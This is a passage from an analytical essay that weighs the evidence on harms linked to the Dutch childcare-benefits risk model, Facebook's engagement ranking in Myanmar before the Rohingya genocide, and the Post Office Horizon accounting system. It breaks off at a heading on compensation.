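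At that time the government had recognised 33,335 victims, so roughly one in six had been through a check that the model triggered. The model may have harmed fewer people than this, because some of the 5,500 will have become victims in a different year or through a different investigation, and some had been selected only for rent benefit. But the figure also leaves out people whom the government recognised later, and anyone harmed because an investigator saw their score. The official totals do not divide the remaining victims between the repayment rule, the group investigations and the blacklist, and one family could be subject to all three.

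It is also hard to say what would have happened without the model. The number of reviews depended on staffing, so the authority would probably have reviewed a similar number of other families. In that case the model mostly shifted the harm towards single, poor and non-Dutch parents. It may also have increased the total harm, since a model good at finding small errors would lead officials to more families whose benefit they could reclaim in full.

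Dienst Toeslagen investigated whether officials treated the model's selections more harshly than other applicants. For childcare benefit, it compared them with applicants whom the authority had checked because they received large amounts, and found no sign of harsher treatment. Excluding extra files picked because they belonged to victims, 146 of 500 applicants selected by the model were recognised victims, compared with 145 of 500 in the other group. However, officials more often marked the model's selections for a manual check of every future change, in 233 of 600 childcare cases compared with 186 in the other group.

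Two professors supervised the study, but it cannot show that the model did no harm. The agency's own staff reviewed the files and did not assess whether the original decisions were right. They deliberately sampled equal numbers of cases with different outcomes, so the proportions do not apply to all applicants. The comparison was also not fully independent, because the check on large benefits had used data prepared for the model. Most importantly, both groups consisted of people under scrutiny. If parents faced the all-or-nothing rule only because they were selected, the selection could have seriously harmed them even if both groups were treated equally harshly afterwards.

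The clearest evidence against the model therefore concerns discrimination. The group it sent for review had higher shares of single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality than the population receiving benefits. The state secretary noted that low earners receive the largest benefits, which explains part of the difference, but accepted that bias could not be ruled out. She also wrote that lacking Dutch nationality could never be enough on its own for selection. This is true of most indicators in a weighted score, and such an indicator can still decide the outcome for an applicant near the cut-off.

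### Debts, families and children in care

Parents who could not repay fell behind on their rent or mortgage. Amnesty International lists debt, unemployment, evictions, bankruptcies, mental illness and divorce among the consequences. Four government advisory bodies had warned in 2016 and 2017 that the benefits system could quickly get people into serious financial trouble.

The most disputed consequence is the removal of children from their parents. Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, first counted 1,115 children taken into care from victims' families between 2015 and 2020, and its later counts were higher. It cautioned that the number does not show why the children were removed. Families with debts, illness or an earlier history of problems are more likely both to get into trouble with benefits and to come to the attention of child protection services. In 2022 the office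 compared victims with otherwise similar families and found no evidence that the scandal had generally made child protection measures more likely. Because this finding is about averages, a benefits debt may still have been the deciding factor in particular families.

Reviewing the individual files could help settle those cases. The government had promised to reassess all of them, but EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* reported in September 2026 that this would not happen for now. One of the couples it interviewed had only recently got both daughters back from a foster family.

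Many parents have struggled to get full compensation. Every recognised victim receives at least €30,000, and the average after a full assessment is more than €40,000, according to the Dutch government's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026). But about 19,000 parents had applied for further damages by March 2026, for losses such as a house or a job, and only 3,300 had received them. One committee had about 9,000 parents waiting and would have needed 15 more years to reach them all, so the government asked those parents to choose a faster procedure.

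Parents who went to court over the delays often won but gained little. In June 2026 the Council of State, the highest administrative court, found that decisions on actual damages had stalled completely and that fining the agency did not speed them up, so the court stopped imposing these penalties. Blik op Nieuws' *Rechtbank legt dwangsommen op aan Dienst Toeslagen voor te trage hersteloperatie* reports that a lower court refused to follow this decision because parents would have no way to enforce a ruling without a penalty.

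### The inquiries and the government's resignation

A parliamentary committee held public hearings in 2020 and published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), that December. It found that for years parents had no real chance of proving their innocence. It blamed the tax authority and the ministers, as well as parliament and the administrative courts, which should have restrained them. Parliament had passed a law that left officials little room to consider individual circumstances. The courts had upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years, although the committee found that the law did not strictly require it. The Council of State abandoned this interpretation only in October 2019.

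Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned over the report on 15 January 2021. Robodebt had no political consequence of this kind while it was running. The resignation shows that Dutch politicians considered the injustice grave, but not how much of it the algorithm caused. The committee's main criticisms would also apply to a benefits office that used only paper files.

Bouwmeester examines the failures of parliament and the courts more closely. He distinguishes checks before the government acts, when parliament can amend a bill, from checks afterwards, when parliament questions ministers and judges review decisions. He argues that shortcomings at both stages helped cause and prolong the scandal. He finds a similar pattern in Norway, Michigan and Australia, where governments pursued welfare fraud rigidly and other branches of the state did too little to stop them. The Norwegian affair came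 from a misreading of European law, not from software, and led to at least 80 wrongful fraud convictions.

A second parliamentary committee investigated anti-fraud policy more broadly and published its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to People and the Law"), in February 2024. The committee held the government, parliament and the courts all responsible and warned that a similar scandal could happen again. It was also more critical of the model. According to Dienst Toeslagen, the committee found that the model lacked statistically relevant indicators and any correction for bias, violated the rights to equal treatment and privacy, and led to unequal treatment and stigma. The committee added that the authority had built the model to find applications with errors, but used it as if errors were a sign of fraud.

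The planned reform mainly changes how childcare support is paid. IamExpat's *Childcare in the Netherlands set to become more affordable in 2027* describes proposals to abolish the benefit in 2029 and have the government pay childcare providers directly, so parents would no longer risk having to repay it. Parliament still has to approve this. The agency has permanently retired the old model, but in late 2024 it was testing a new one for selecting rent-benefit cases.

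### The dispute over victim numbers

When the cabinet decided in 2020 to compensate the victims, it expected several thousand. The well-known estimate of 26,000 is, according to Bouwmeester, the number of recipients the authority wrongly labelled as deliberate frauds between 2012 and 2018. By mid-2021, 42,000 parents had come forward. By January 2024, 68,376 had applied, and the government had recognised 33,335 of them as victims. Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026) gives the latest official figures of about 69,000 applicants and more than 43,000 recognised victims.

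The estimate of 26,000 covered people falsely accused of fraud in a limited period. The recovery scheme covers more years, and it also accepts people who suffered from the strictness of the rules or whom the authority treated with bias. So the rise to 43,000 does not show that the first estimate missed 17,000 people.

In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that many people recognised as victims of the scandal were not victims. Seven people closely involved in the compensation scheme put the number at 20,000 or more of the 44,000 who had received compensation, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). NRC also relied on internal emails and memos.

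The dispute is about warning letters, which gave parents a chance to respond before their benefits were stopped. The government had decided that stopping a benefit without first sending one counted as bias. It assumed that the authority's records of these letters were incomplete, so it believed parents who said they had not received one. Officials warned from the start that the records contradicted many of these claims, but successive state secretaries blocked the use of the records. The government's own auditors eventually examined them and found them accurate. NRC's sources said that politicians and senior officials had been afraid of seeming to mistreat the same parents again.

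The finance ministry did not explicitly deny the report, but said that a well-founded number would require reassessing every file. According to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), the ministry will not ask for the money back, and the errors delayed help for the real victims.

Someone who does not qualify as a victim of bias may still have been harmed. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gezin dat helemaal geen slachtoffer toeslagenschandaal was kreeg toch 7 ton* describes a family that received more than €690,000. The authority had reclaimed tens of thousands of euros for the years 2006 to 2009, at first because the mother sent in her documents late, and later because it could not establish that the children had attended childcare. She repaid the money over eight years. Using the letter records, a court found that the authority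 had asked her for proof several times and was entitled to reclaim the benefit. The demands were high but lawful. The family's lawyer expects to appeal. Whether she belongs in a count of the scandal's harm depends on whether the count covers unlawful acts, disproportionate debts or any hardship.

If NRC's sources are right, at most about 24,000 of the compensated parents were genuine victims. This is close to the old estimate of 26,000, but the match proves little because the 24,000 excludes genuine victims who never applied or whom the government wrongly rejected. Their number is unknown, and a family that had moved abroad, given up on the authorities or never connected its debts with the scandal would be easy to miss. Unlike air crash investigators, who can check the dead against a passenger list, the government had to construct its list of victims years later from incomplete files and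 people's memories of letters, while offering at least €30,000 to everyone on it.

Errors in the list also distort research on the scandal's effects. Suppose the scandal raised the chance of some harm, such as losing a child to foster care, by two percentage points for genuine victims. If 45% of the people on the list were not victims and had no added risk, a researcher comparing everyone on it with similar families would find an increase of only 1.1 points, which is easier to mistake for chance. Counting too many victims can therefore lead researchers to underestimate the harm to each one, even though it makes the scandal look larger.

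## Facebook's feed and the violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar

In 2017 Myanmar's security forces killed thousands of Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in the western state of Rakhine, and drove more than 700,000 others into Bangladesh. Hatred of the Rohingya had been spreading for years on Facebook, whose software decides which posts each user sees first. That software is narrow AI in Aguirre's sense, as is the Dutch risk-classification model.

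Almost nobody disputes how terrible the outcome was, so the argument is mainly about whether it can be attributed to Facebook's feed. Soldiers did most of the killing, and the state had persecuted the Rohingya since long before Facebook existed. Blaming the feed requires three claims, each with weaker evidence than the one before: that Facebook carried hateful posts, that its ranking gave them a larger audience than they would otherwise have had, and that the larger audience led to more violence.

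### The army's campaign

About 815,000 Rohingya lived in northern Rakhine before the army's 2017 campaign. Laws and official practice had long restricted their citizenship, movement, marriages and births, as Aceris Law recounts in *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026). On 25 August 2017 an armed group, the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army (ARSA), attacked at least 30 security outposts. The army began what it called clearance operations the same day.

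Over several weeks in August and September, soldiers raped and massacred Rohingya civilians and burned all or part of 392 villages, according to WGCU's *The U.N.'s top court rules Myanmar committed genocide against the Rohingya* (2026). Civilians joined some of the attacks, and the state did nothing to stop them.

On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice ruled by nine votes to six in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) that Myanmar had committed genocide, the first time it had held a state responsible for that crime. Myanmar had argued that its forces were fighting insurgents. The judges accepted that the insurgent group ARSA had carried out attacks, but found that the methodical burning of villages and the targeting of children did not fit a campaign against insurgents. The six dissenters accepted that the army had committed serious human rights violations, but thought that forced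 displacement or collective punishment could also explain its actions, according to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*.

### Estimates of the death toll

The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) made the best-known early estimate of the death toll. In November 2017 its staff asked refugee households in Bangladesh who had died since the violence began. They found that 2.26% of household members had died in the 31 days from 25 August, with a margin of error from 1.87% to 2.73%. MSF applied this range to the roughly 504,000 recent arrivals in the camps it surveyed and estimated between 9,400 and 13,800 deaths. Relatives attributed about 72% of the deaths to violence, so MSF estimated at least 6,700 killings.

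This method misses families in which nobody survived to answer. It could also overcount deaths if people misremembered dates or included relatives from other households. Ordinary deaths, which make a total for Robodebt so hard to calculate, have little effect on this estimate. At a normal death rate of about 8 per 1,000 a year, some 340 of the 504,000 people would have died in a month anyway.

Other estimates are much higher. *Forced Migration of Rohingya* (Habib et al., 2018) extrapolated from interviews with more than 3,000 refugee households to estimate about 24,000 killings. A group of Southeast Asian parliamentarians used a Bangladeshi count of children who had lost one or both parents to estimate that more than 43,000 parents were missing and presumed dead. If officials counted siblings separately, that total includes the same parents more than once. Myanmar's government acknowledged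 only about 400 deaths in the first weeks and described most of the dead as insurgents.

The UN's fact-finding mission considered an estimate of up to 10,000 deaths conservative. The International Court of Justice found that the evidence supported at least 10,000, but did not fix a total. According to *International Court of Justice's judgment on Myanmar's genocide of Rohingya people* (deHahn, 2026), the judges found that security forces had killed 1.2% of the Rohingya in the country. That percentage matches 10,000 deaths among the 815,000 Rohingya of northern Rakhine, so it probably refers to that region rather than the whole country. Even MSF's minimum of 6,700 killings averages more than 200 a day over a month.

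### How engagement ranking works

Engagement ranking means ordering posts by the reactions, comments and shares they are predicted to draw. The alternative is a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. In simplified form, Facebook's ranking works as follows:

1. The software collects the posts a user could see, mainly from friends, groups the user has joined and pages the user follows.
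2. For each post, statistical models trained on past behaviour predict how likely this user is to like it, comment on it, share it or react in some other way.
3. The software multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, and adds up the results. With probabilities *p* and weights *w*, the score is *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … for all the kinds of response.
4. It adjusts the score for other considerations, such as signs that a post breaks the rules, and shows the highest-scoring posts first.
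5. The user's response becomes new data for the models. If the user shares the post, it also becomes a candidate for the feeds of that user's friends.

Suppose, for illustration, that the weights are 1 for a like, 5 for an angry reaction and 10 for a comment or a share. A photograph of a village festival has a 12% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a comment and a 0.5% chance of a share, so it scores 0.12 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.27. A false rumour that Muslims are storing weapons in a mosque has a 4% chance of a like, a 6% chance of an angry reaction, a 4% chance of a comment and a 3% chance of a share, so it scores 0.04 + 0.30 + 0.40 + 0.30 = 1.04, almost four times as much.

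Now suppose that half of the comments on the rumour call it a lie. They still add 0.20 to its score, because the formula counts a comment as engagement whether the writer agrees or objects. It also counts an angry reaction whether the user is angry at Muslims or at the author of the post. People who argue with a hateful post can therefore spread it further. The company could prevent this by training a model to recognise hostile replies or by lowering the weights, but it would have to do so deliberately and in the users' own language.

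Small advantages in ranking can have large effects on a post's total audience. If each share brings a post to 25 new viewers and 3% of viewers share it, then every viewer leads to 0.75 further viewers on average. A post that starts with *N* viewers ends with *N*/(1 − 0.75), or four times as many. If better placement raises the 25 viewers to 30, every viewer leads to 0.9 others and the final audience is ten times *N*. A 20% increase in viewers per share therefore makes the final audience two and a half times as large. Real networks are more complicated, because the same people see a post twice and interest fades, but the example shows why a single change in position isn't enough to determine the effect of ranking.

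The weights Facebook used to rank its feed became public through internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed in 2021. Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in the Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that from 2017 the company gave an emoji reaction, including the angry face, five times the weight of a like. It later reduced the angry face's weight in stages, reaching zero in 2020. In January 2018 Facebook made its better-known change to "meaningful social interactions", which gave comments and shares much more weight. This change came too late to have contributed to the killings of August and September 2017, although critics sometimes cite it in discussions of Myanmar.

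### The hateful posts on Facebook

Facebook became almost the whole internet for many people in Myanmar after mobile data became cheap in 2014. In March 2018 Marzuki Darusman, who chaired the UN mission, told reporters that social media had played a "determining role" in the country (Reuters, *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis*, 2018).

The mission's written conclusions, in the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission on Myanmar* (2018), were more cautious. The report called the role of social media significant and Facebook's response slow and ineffective, but said that how far posts had led to discrimination and violence still needed independent examination. It also expressed regret that Facebook could not provide figures on the spread of hate speech in Myanmar. The mission established that Facebook had hosted a great deal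 of hateful material and believed that this material had made people more receptive to calls for violence, but it did not measure the effect of the feed's ranking.

Its longer companion volume, the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the detailed findings of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2018), gives the example of a post that accused a human rights defender of treason for supposedly cooperating with the mission. Users shared the post more than 1,000 times, and some commented that he should be killed. The investigators reported it to Facebook four times, and each time the company replied that it did not break the rules. Facebook removed the post only after the mission went through a personal contact, and copies were still circulating months later.

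Reuters found more than 1,000 posts, comments and images attacking Rohingya and other Muslims still on Facebook in August 2018. It also reported that in early 2015 Facebook had only two Burmese speakers reviewing problematic posts. After this investigation, Facebook acknowledged that it had been "too slow" to respond to incitement in Myanmar, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *U.N. Calls for Myanmar Generals to Be Tried for Genocide*.

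Some of the material came from the army. Mozur (2018) reported in the New York Times that military personnel had set up pages that appeared to be about pop stars and other celebrities, built large followings and then used the pages to spread propaganda. The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), a UN body that collects evidence of international crimes, later studied this network in *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024). Its investigators examined posts on 43 pages between July and December 2017, starting 55 days before ARSA's attacks. They identified more than 10,000 hateful posts and traced apparently unrelated pages to shared administrators and to internet addresses that the military used.

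This is the strongest evidence of an organised campaign on Facebook, but it concerns the people who produced the posts and is of little use for judging the feed's role. The investigators chose pages that Meta, Facebook's parent company, had already removed in August 2018, so the sample cannot show what share of all content in Myanmar was hateful. It also does not separate readers who saw a post because they followed the page from those who saw it because the ranking moved it up.

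Evidence from this network reached the International Court of Justice. In *ICJ – The Gambia v. Myanmar*, the IIMM lists its analysis of the pages among nine reports it gave the parties. According to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case*, The Gambia used the analysis to argue that the military had deliberately produced and promoted hate speech. The judges agreed that the military had run a coordinated network, and they took the network into account when assessing whether Myanmar intended to destroy the Rohingya as a group. deHahn quotes their view that the hate speech had portrayed the Rohingya as subhuman and as a violent threat, and so helped create a climate for targeting them.

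However, the court voted 14 to one to reject a separate claim that Myanmar had directly and publicly incited private persons to commit genocide. Neither finding concerns the ranking software. The military's fake celebrity pages can be evidence of its intentions even if nobody read them.

### Evidence that ranking amplified the hatred

In 2018 Facebook commissioned the consultancy BSR (Business for Social Responsibility) to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar. BSR interviewed about 60 people there and concluded that Facebook had become useful to people who wanted to incite violence, but noted that nobody fully understood how posts related to harm offline. When Facebook published the assessment that November, it agreed that it had not done enough before 2018 to prevent such use of its platform. Journalists have often treated this admission of inadequate prevention as an admission that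 Facebook caused the violence. BSR concentrated on moderation, content rules and the political setting, and did not test how the feed ranked posts.

Amnesty International's *The social atrocity* (2022) makes the stronger accusation that Meta's algorithms "proactively amplified and promoted" content inciting violence and hatred. Amnesty based this accusation on interviews with Rohingya refugees, earlier investigations and the documents Haugen had disclosed. In one of these documents, from 2019, employees wrote of "compelling evidence" that virality, recommendations and optimising for engagement were a significant part of why hate speech and misinformation flourished on Facebook. According to an internal presentation from 2016, 64% of all joins to extremist groups were due to the company's own recommendations.

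These documents record what employees with access to the data believed. But the 64% figure came from research on Germany, and it is about software that suggests groups to join, not the ranking of posts in the feed. The 2019 document describes Facebook worldwide and gives no figure for Myanmar.

Amnesty also cites an internal case about Myanmar, involving a video posted by a supporter of Wirathu, a nationalist monk known for his sermons against Muslims. More than 70% of the video's views came from "chaining", in which Facebook automatically offers another video after the one a user has chosen. This is direct evidence of amplification, since most viewers had not looked for the video. However, most of the disclosed documents date from 2019 or later, and one video cannot show how the feed treated millions of posts in 2017.

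The claim that Facebook's feed amplified hatred of the Rohingya before the killings is an inference. Facebook rewarded engagement, content that provoked fear and anger drew a lot of engagement, and there was a great deal of it on Facebook in Myanmar. Opinio Juris' *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’* (2018) gives an early version of this argument and adds that deleting accounts is not enough while the ranking still favours such posts. It would be surprising if the feed had been neutral, but the inference does not show how large the effect was. The size matters because monks, newspapers and state officials were also spreading hatred of the Rohingya outside Facebook.

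Some of the worst rumours spread through Facebook Messenger rather than the feed. In September 2017, chain messages warned Buddhists that Muslims were about to attack, while other messages warned Muslims of an attack by Buddhists. Messenger delivers messages from one person to another without ranking them by predicted engagement, so a chronological feed would not have stopped these rumours.

### Why the feed's part in the killing is hard to isolate

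Riots in Mandalay in July 2014 give some reason to think that Facebook posts could start violence in Myanmar. A false accusation that a Muslim teashop owner had raped a Buddhist employee spread on Facebook, with Wirathu's help, and mobs attacked Muslim neighbourhoods. Two people died. The riots subsided after the government blocked Facebook in the city and imposed a curfew, but nobody can tell how much the block contributed. The riots also don't show whether ranking helped the accusation spread.

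The timing of online hatred in 2017 is also hard to interpret. The digital researcher Raymond Serrato examined about 15,000 posts from a hardline Buddhist nationalist Facebook group with some 55,000 members, and found that activity jumped around the ARSA attacks of 25 August. The posts could have encouraged violence, but activity would also have jumped if members were reacting to the news, in which case the violence caused the posts.

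No published study appears to estimate how many of the killings would not have happened without engagement ranking, or even without Facebook. Most of the deaths occurred within about a month in one part of one state, whereas any contribution from the feed would have built up over years, as millions of people saw somewhat more hatred than they otherwise would have. The ranking also reached the whole country at much the same time, so researchers cannot easily compare townships with and without it.

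The command structure makes the comparison even harder. Generals ordered the campaign, ran part of the propaganda and had carried out earlier operations against the Rohingya without much help from social media. The feed could have affected the campaign by making local civilians more willing to join in, soldiers more willing to obey, or the generals more confident that the public would approve. Each effect would need different evidence, and the generals may have made only a few decisions in private, too few to show a measurable pattern.

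If civilians had been the main killers, a researcher could compare places that got mobile coverage early with similar places that got it later. This would still measure the effect of access to Facebook as a whole, so isolating the effect of the ranking would require the company's records of who saw which posts and the order those posts would have had if sorted by date. Facebook did not provide even basic figures on hate speech in Myanmar, as the mission complained in 2018.

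### Studies of media and ethnic violence elsewhere

Researchers have better evidence from other countries. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), Müller and Schwarz studied more than 3,000 attacks on refugees in Germany over about two years. They tracked the number of posts about refugees each week on the Facebook page of the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland, and compared towns with high Facebook use to otherwise similar towns with low use. One of their measures of local use was the number of people who interacted with Nutella's German Facebook page. In weeks with more anti-refugee posts, attacks rose more in the towns with higher use.

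Towns with many Facebook users might differ in other ways, so the researchers also looked at local internet failures and outages of Facebook itself. During these disruptions, the link between online hatred and attacks disappeared. This is fairly convincing evidence that access to Facebook helped turn hostility into crime. But an outage removes everything, including private messages, groups and the posts themselves, so this evidence does not show how much ranking contributed.

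Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues (2019), in *Social Media and Xenophobia*, used an accident in the history of VK, Russia's largest social network, to estimate its effect on ethnic hate crime. VK's founder, Pavel Durov, recruited the first users among his fellow students in St Petersburg, who then invited friends from home. Cities that happened to have more students there in those particular years adopted VK earlier. In the cities with the strongest nationalist feeling before VK existed, 10% more users led to about 20% more ethnic hate crimes, but VK had no effect where nationalism had been weak. The increase was largest for crimes with several perpetrators, as one would expect if people used the network to find accomplices.

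The Russian result fits Myanmar in one respect, since hostility to the Rohingya was already strong. It also weakens the case against engagement ranking in particular, because VK introduced its algorithmic feed only in 2016, after most of the period studied. A social network can apparently increase hate crime without such a feed.

Hate crimes by small groups are very different from genocide. The closest quantitative study of propaganda during mass killing is *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014), which examined RTLM, a radio station that urged Rwanda's Hutu majority to kill Tutsis in 1994. Hills blocked its signal in some villages but not in others nearby, so Yanagizawa-Drott could compare participation in the genocide with and without the broadcasts. He estimated that they accounted for about 10% of participation, or some 51,000 perpetrators. A similar share of the deaths in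 Myanmar would be about 1,000, but there is no good reason to transfer the figure, since RTLM openly called on civilians to kill and civilians did much of the killing in Rwanda. Still, the study shows that a medium can be responsible for a large amount of violence without being its main cause.

### Experiments that change the feed

Experiments on ranking itself have a much cleaner design but measure milder outcomes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli et al., 2025) reports an experiment that showed several hundred Twitter users posts from their engagement-ranked feed alongside the posts a chronological feed would have given them. Of the political posts the algorithm selected, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 38%. Ranking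 therefore amplified hostile content by roughly a fifth. The users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm had chosen.

Seeing more hostility does not necessarily change people's attitudes much. Guess and colleagues (2023), working with Meta, randomly assigned some of a sample of more than 23,000 American Facebook users to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 election. These users saw less uncivil content but more political content, and posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds. There was no detectable change in their political polarisation. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) later objected that Meta had taken emergency measures against misinformation during the experiment, so its ordinary ranking might have done worse in comparison with the chronological feed.

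A more targeted change had a measurable effect. In *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (2025), Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) during the 2024 US election campaign. They moved posts expressing hostility to political opponents or support for undemocratic measures down in some users' feeds and up in others'. After ten days, users who saw less of this content felt about two points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about two points colder.

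Gauthier and colleagues (2026), in *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to an algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed made people's views on several issues more conservative. Switching the other way had no comparable effect, partly because the algorithm had led people to follow new accounts, which they kept following after it was turned off. Neither switch changed hostility between the parties.

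This asymmetry makes it harder to use such experiments to clear Facebook in Myanmar. If a feed has lasting effects on whom people follow, turning it off for three months underestimates the effect of years of exposure. The experiments also changed the feeds of scattered individuals while everyone around them kept the old ranking, so they cannot detect how a society changes when politicians, monks and soldiers learn which posts spread best. On the other hand, none of these experiments measured violence, and a two-point change in American voters' feelings is weak evidence that a feed can lead people to help burn a village.

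### Meta's reply and the lawsuits

Meta has generally attributed the problem to misuse and slow moderation. According to PBS News' *Amnesty report finds Facebook amplified hate ahead of Rohingya massacre in Myanmar* (2022), the company had for years described itself as a neutral platform that malicious people had abused. In response to Amnesty, Meta's regional policy director, Rafael Frankel, said the company supported efforts to hold Myanmar's military accountable and had voluntarily given data to the UN investigators and to The Gambia. Meta had also hired about 100 Burmese-speaking reviewers by late 2018, and it banned the military from its platforms after the February 2021 coup.

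Nick Clegg, then a senior Facebook executive, defended the feed's ranking in his 2021 essay *You and the Algorithm*. He argued that the company had no commercial interest in promoting extreme content, because advertisers do not want to appear next to it and users who have bad experiences leave. This is a reasonable point about Facebook's long-term interests, but it does not establish what the ranking did in a small market with few reviewers. Employees had also written in 2019 that optimising for engagement helped hate speech to flourish.

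Rohingya refugees sued Meta in California in December 2021 and sought at least $150 billion. In the remaining case, two women allege that Facebook's algorithms, which they trace to design choices made in 2009, contributed to attacks on their villages. On 28 April 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their claims because of Section 230, a US law that protects internet companies from liability for what users post (Curley, *9th Circ. Finds Section 230 Blocks Meta Genocide Claims*, 2026). The women asked the full court to rehear the case, and Meta opposed the request in June (Curley, *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*, 2026). The dismissal rests on immunity, so the court did not have to decide whether the algorithms had contributed to the attacks, and there has been no trial at which Meta had to produce its records.

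The Gambia's case could not settle this either, because only states can be parties before the International Court of Justice, and Meta owes nothing under the judgment. The judgment is final and binding on Myanmar, though the court has no means of enforcing it. Myanmar must allow the Rohingya to return safely and pay compensation where it cannot restore what they lost. According to Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026), the court did not fix an amount and gave Myanmar two years to report on its measures and propose compensation. Myanmar's government called the ruling unfair and a "great disappointment", according to AFP's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026).

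## The Post Office's Horizon and Michigan's MiDAS, two failures of ordinary software

The British Post Office introduced the Horizon accounting system in its branches in 1999. Michigan's unemployment agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) from 2013 to 2015 to find claimants guilty of fraud. Horizon recorded sales and added up cash, and MiDAS followed fixed rules written by officials. Like Robodebt's software, both were narrow systems that did not learn from data, so they help to distinguish harms that depend on machine learning from those that do not.

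### How Horizon produced false shortfalls

Self-employed postmasters run most British post offices under contract. They regularly check the cash in the branch against their accounts, and if there is less than there should be, the branch has a shortfall. With paper accounts, a postmaster could go back through the entries to find the mistake. Horizon, which the technology company Fujitsu supplied, calculated the expected amount itself. Computer Weekly's *Post Office Horizon scandal explained* reports that unexplained shortfalls increased almost as soon as branches installed it, and that postmasters could no longer trace the cause. Their contracts still made them responsible for the missing money.

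One Horizon fault is named after the Scottish village of Dalmellington, where in 2015 a postmistress entered a delivery of £8,000 in cash. The screen stayed open when she pressed Enter, so she pressed it again, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times, for a total of £32,000. This left the branch with an apparent shortfall of £24,000. Fujitsu later found 112 duplicated deliveries at 88 branches over about five years.

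Mr Justice Fraser examined this fault and many others in a December 2019 High Court judgment, in a lawsuit by about 555 claimants, most of them postmasters. He also found that Fujitsu employees could alter branch accounts remotely without the postmaster's knowledge. Some shortfalls were real, because postmasters and their staff also made mistakes. Second Sight (2015), a firm of forensic accountants the Post Office had hired, found problems where Horizon exchanged data with other systems, and criticised the Post Office for giving postmasters little help investigating discrepancies.

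The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), a public inquiry led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, found that some Fujitsu employees knew before the launch that Horizon could show losses that did not exist. Postmasters began to complain almost immediately. Yet the Post Office, in Williams's words, "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

### The presumption that computers work correctly

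The Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors in England who wanted to use a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, the official body that reviews English law, considered this impractical for complex systems, and Parliament repealed the rule. From April 2000, while the Post Office was still installing Horizon, courts instead presumed that a computer had been working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, as they had long done for mechanical devices.

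A defendant could rebut the presumption by pointing to evidence of a fault, and the prosecution then had to prove that the system was reliable. But postmasters could see only their own screens and printouts. Fujitsu held the technical records, and the Post Office did not disclose the faults it knew about.

The presumption also makes it easy to confuse the probability that the software handles an account correctly with the probability that a shortfall it reports is real. Suppose 14,000 branches each complete 52 weekly accounts a year, and the software creates a false shortfall in one account in 10,000. That gives about 73 false shortfalls among 728,000 accounts. If postmasters steal similar amounts in 50 other cases, then 73 of the 123 shortfalls that might reach a court, or 59%, are false, even though the software handles 99.99% of accounts correctly.

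The Post Office was the alleged victim in these cases and usually also the prosecutor. Its security department investigated unexplained shortfalls and recommended whether to prosecute, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office investigators saw subpostmasters as enemies and that's what they became*. Prosecutors often charged postmasters with both theft and false accounting, the offence of signing accounts they knew to be wrong. A conviction for theft would probably lead to immediate imprisonment, while someone who admitted false accounting could hope for a suspended or community sentence. Williams has little doubt that lawyers advised many defendants to plead guilty to false accounting. After a guilty plea, no trial tested the Horizon figures.

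After a conviction, the Post Office could ask the court to confiscate the supposed proceeds of the crime, and defendants who failed to pay faced more time in prison. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions and called the prosecutions an "affront to the conscience of the court", as Computer Weekly's *Post Office dishonesty in Horizon scandal* reports. The judges mainly criticised the Post Office for failing to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon, which defendants needed to know about to rebut the presumption.

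### Convictions, claimants and deaths

Williams estimates that courts across the United Kingdom convicted about 1,000 people on the basis of Horizon evidence and acquitted another 50 to 60, perhaps more. Many of those acquitted still lost their businesses and their standing in the community. The Post Office suspended thousands of postmasters, far more than it prosecuted, and many repaid losses that had never occurred. In mid-2025, about 10,000 claimants were eligible for compensation. Some had lost less than £100, while others had gone to prison or become bankrupt.

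The Post Office gave the inquiry the names of 13 people, six of them former postmasters, whose families attribute their suicides to false shortfalls. Williams could not make a definitive finding that Horizon caused all 13 deaths, but considered it a real possibility and thought there might be others that nobody had reported. At least 59 people told the inquiry they had contemplated suicide, and ten of them had attempted it.

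As with Robodebt, the total cannot show how many deaths the scandal caused, because the link to Horizon depends on the circumstances of each death. Out of concern for the families, the inquiry looked closely at only one, that of the postmaster Martin Griffiths.

### Compensation and the inquiry in late 2026

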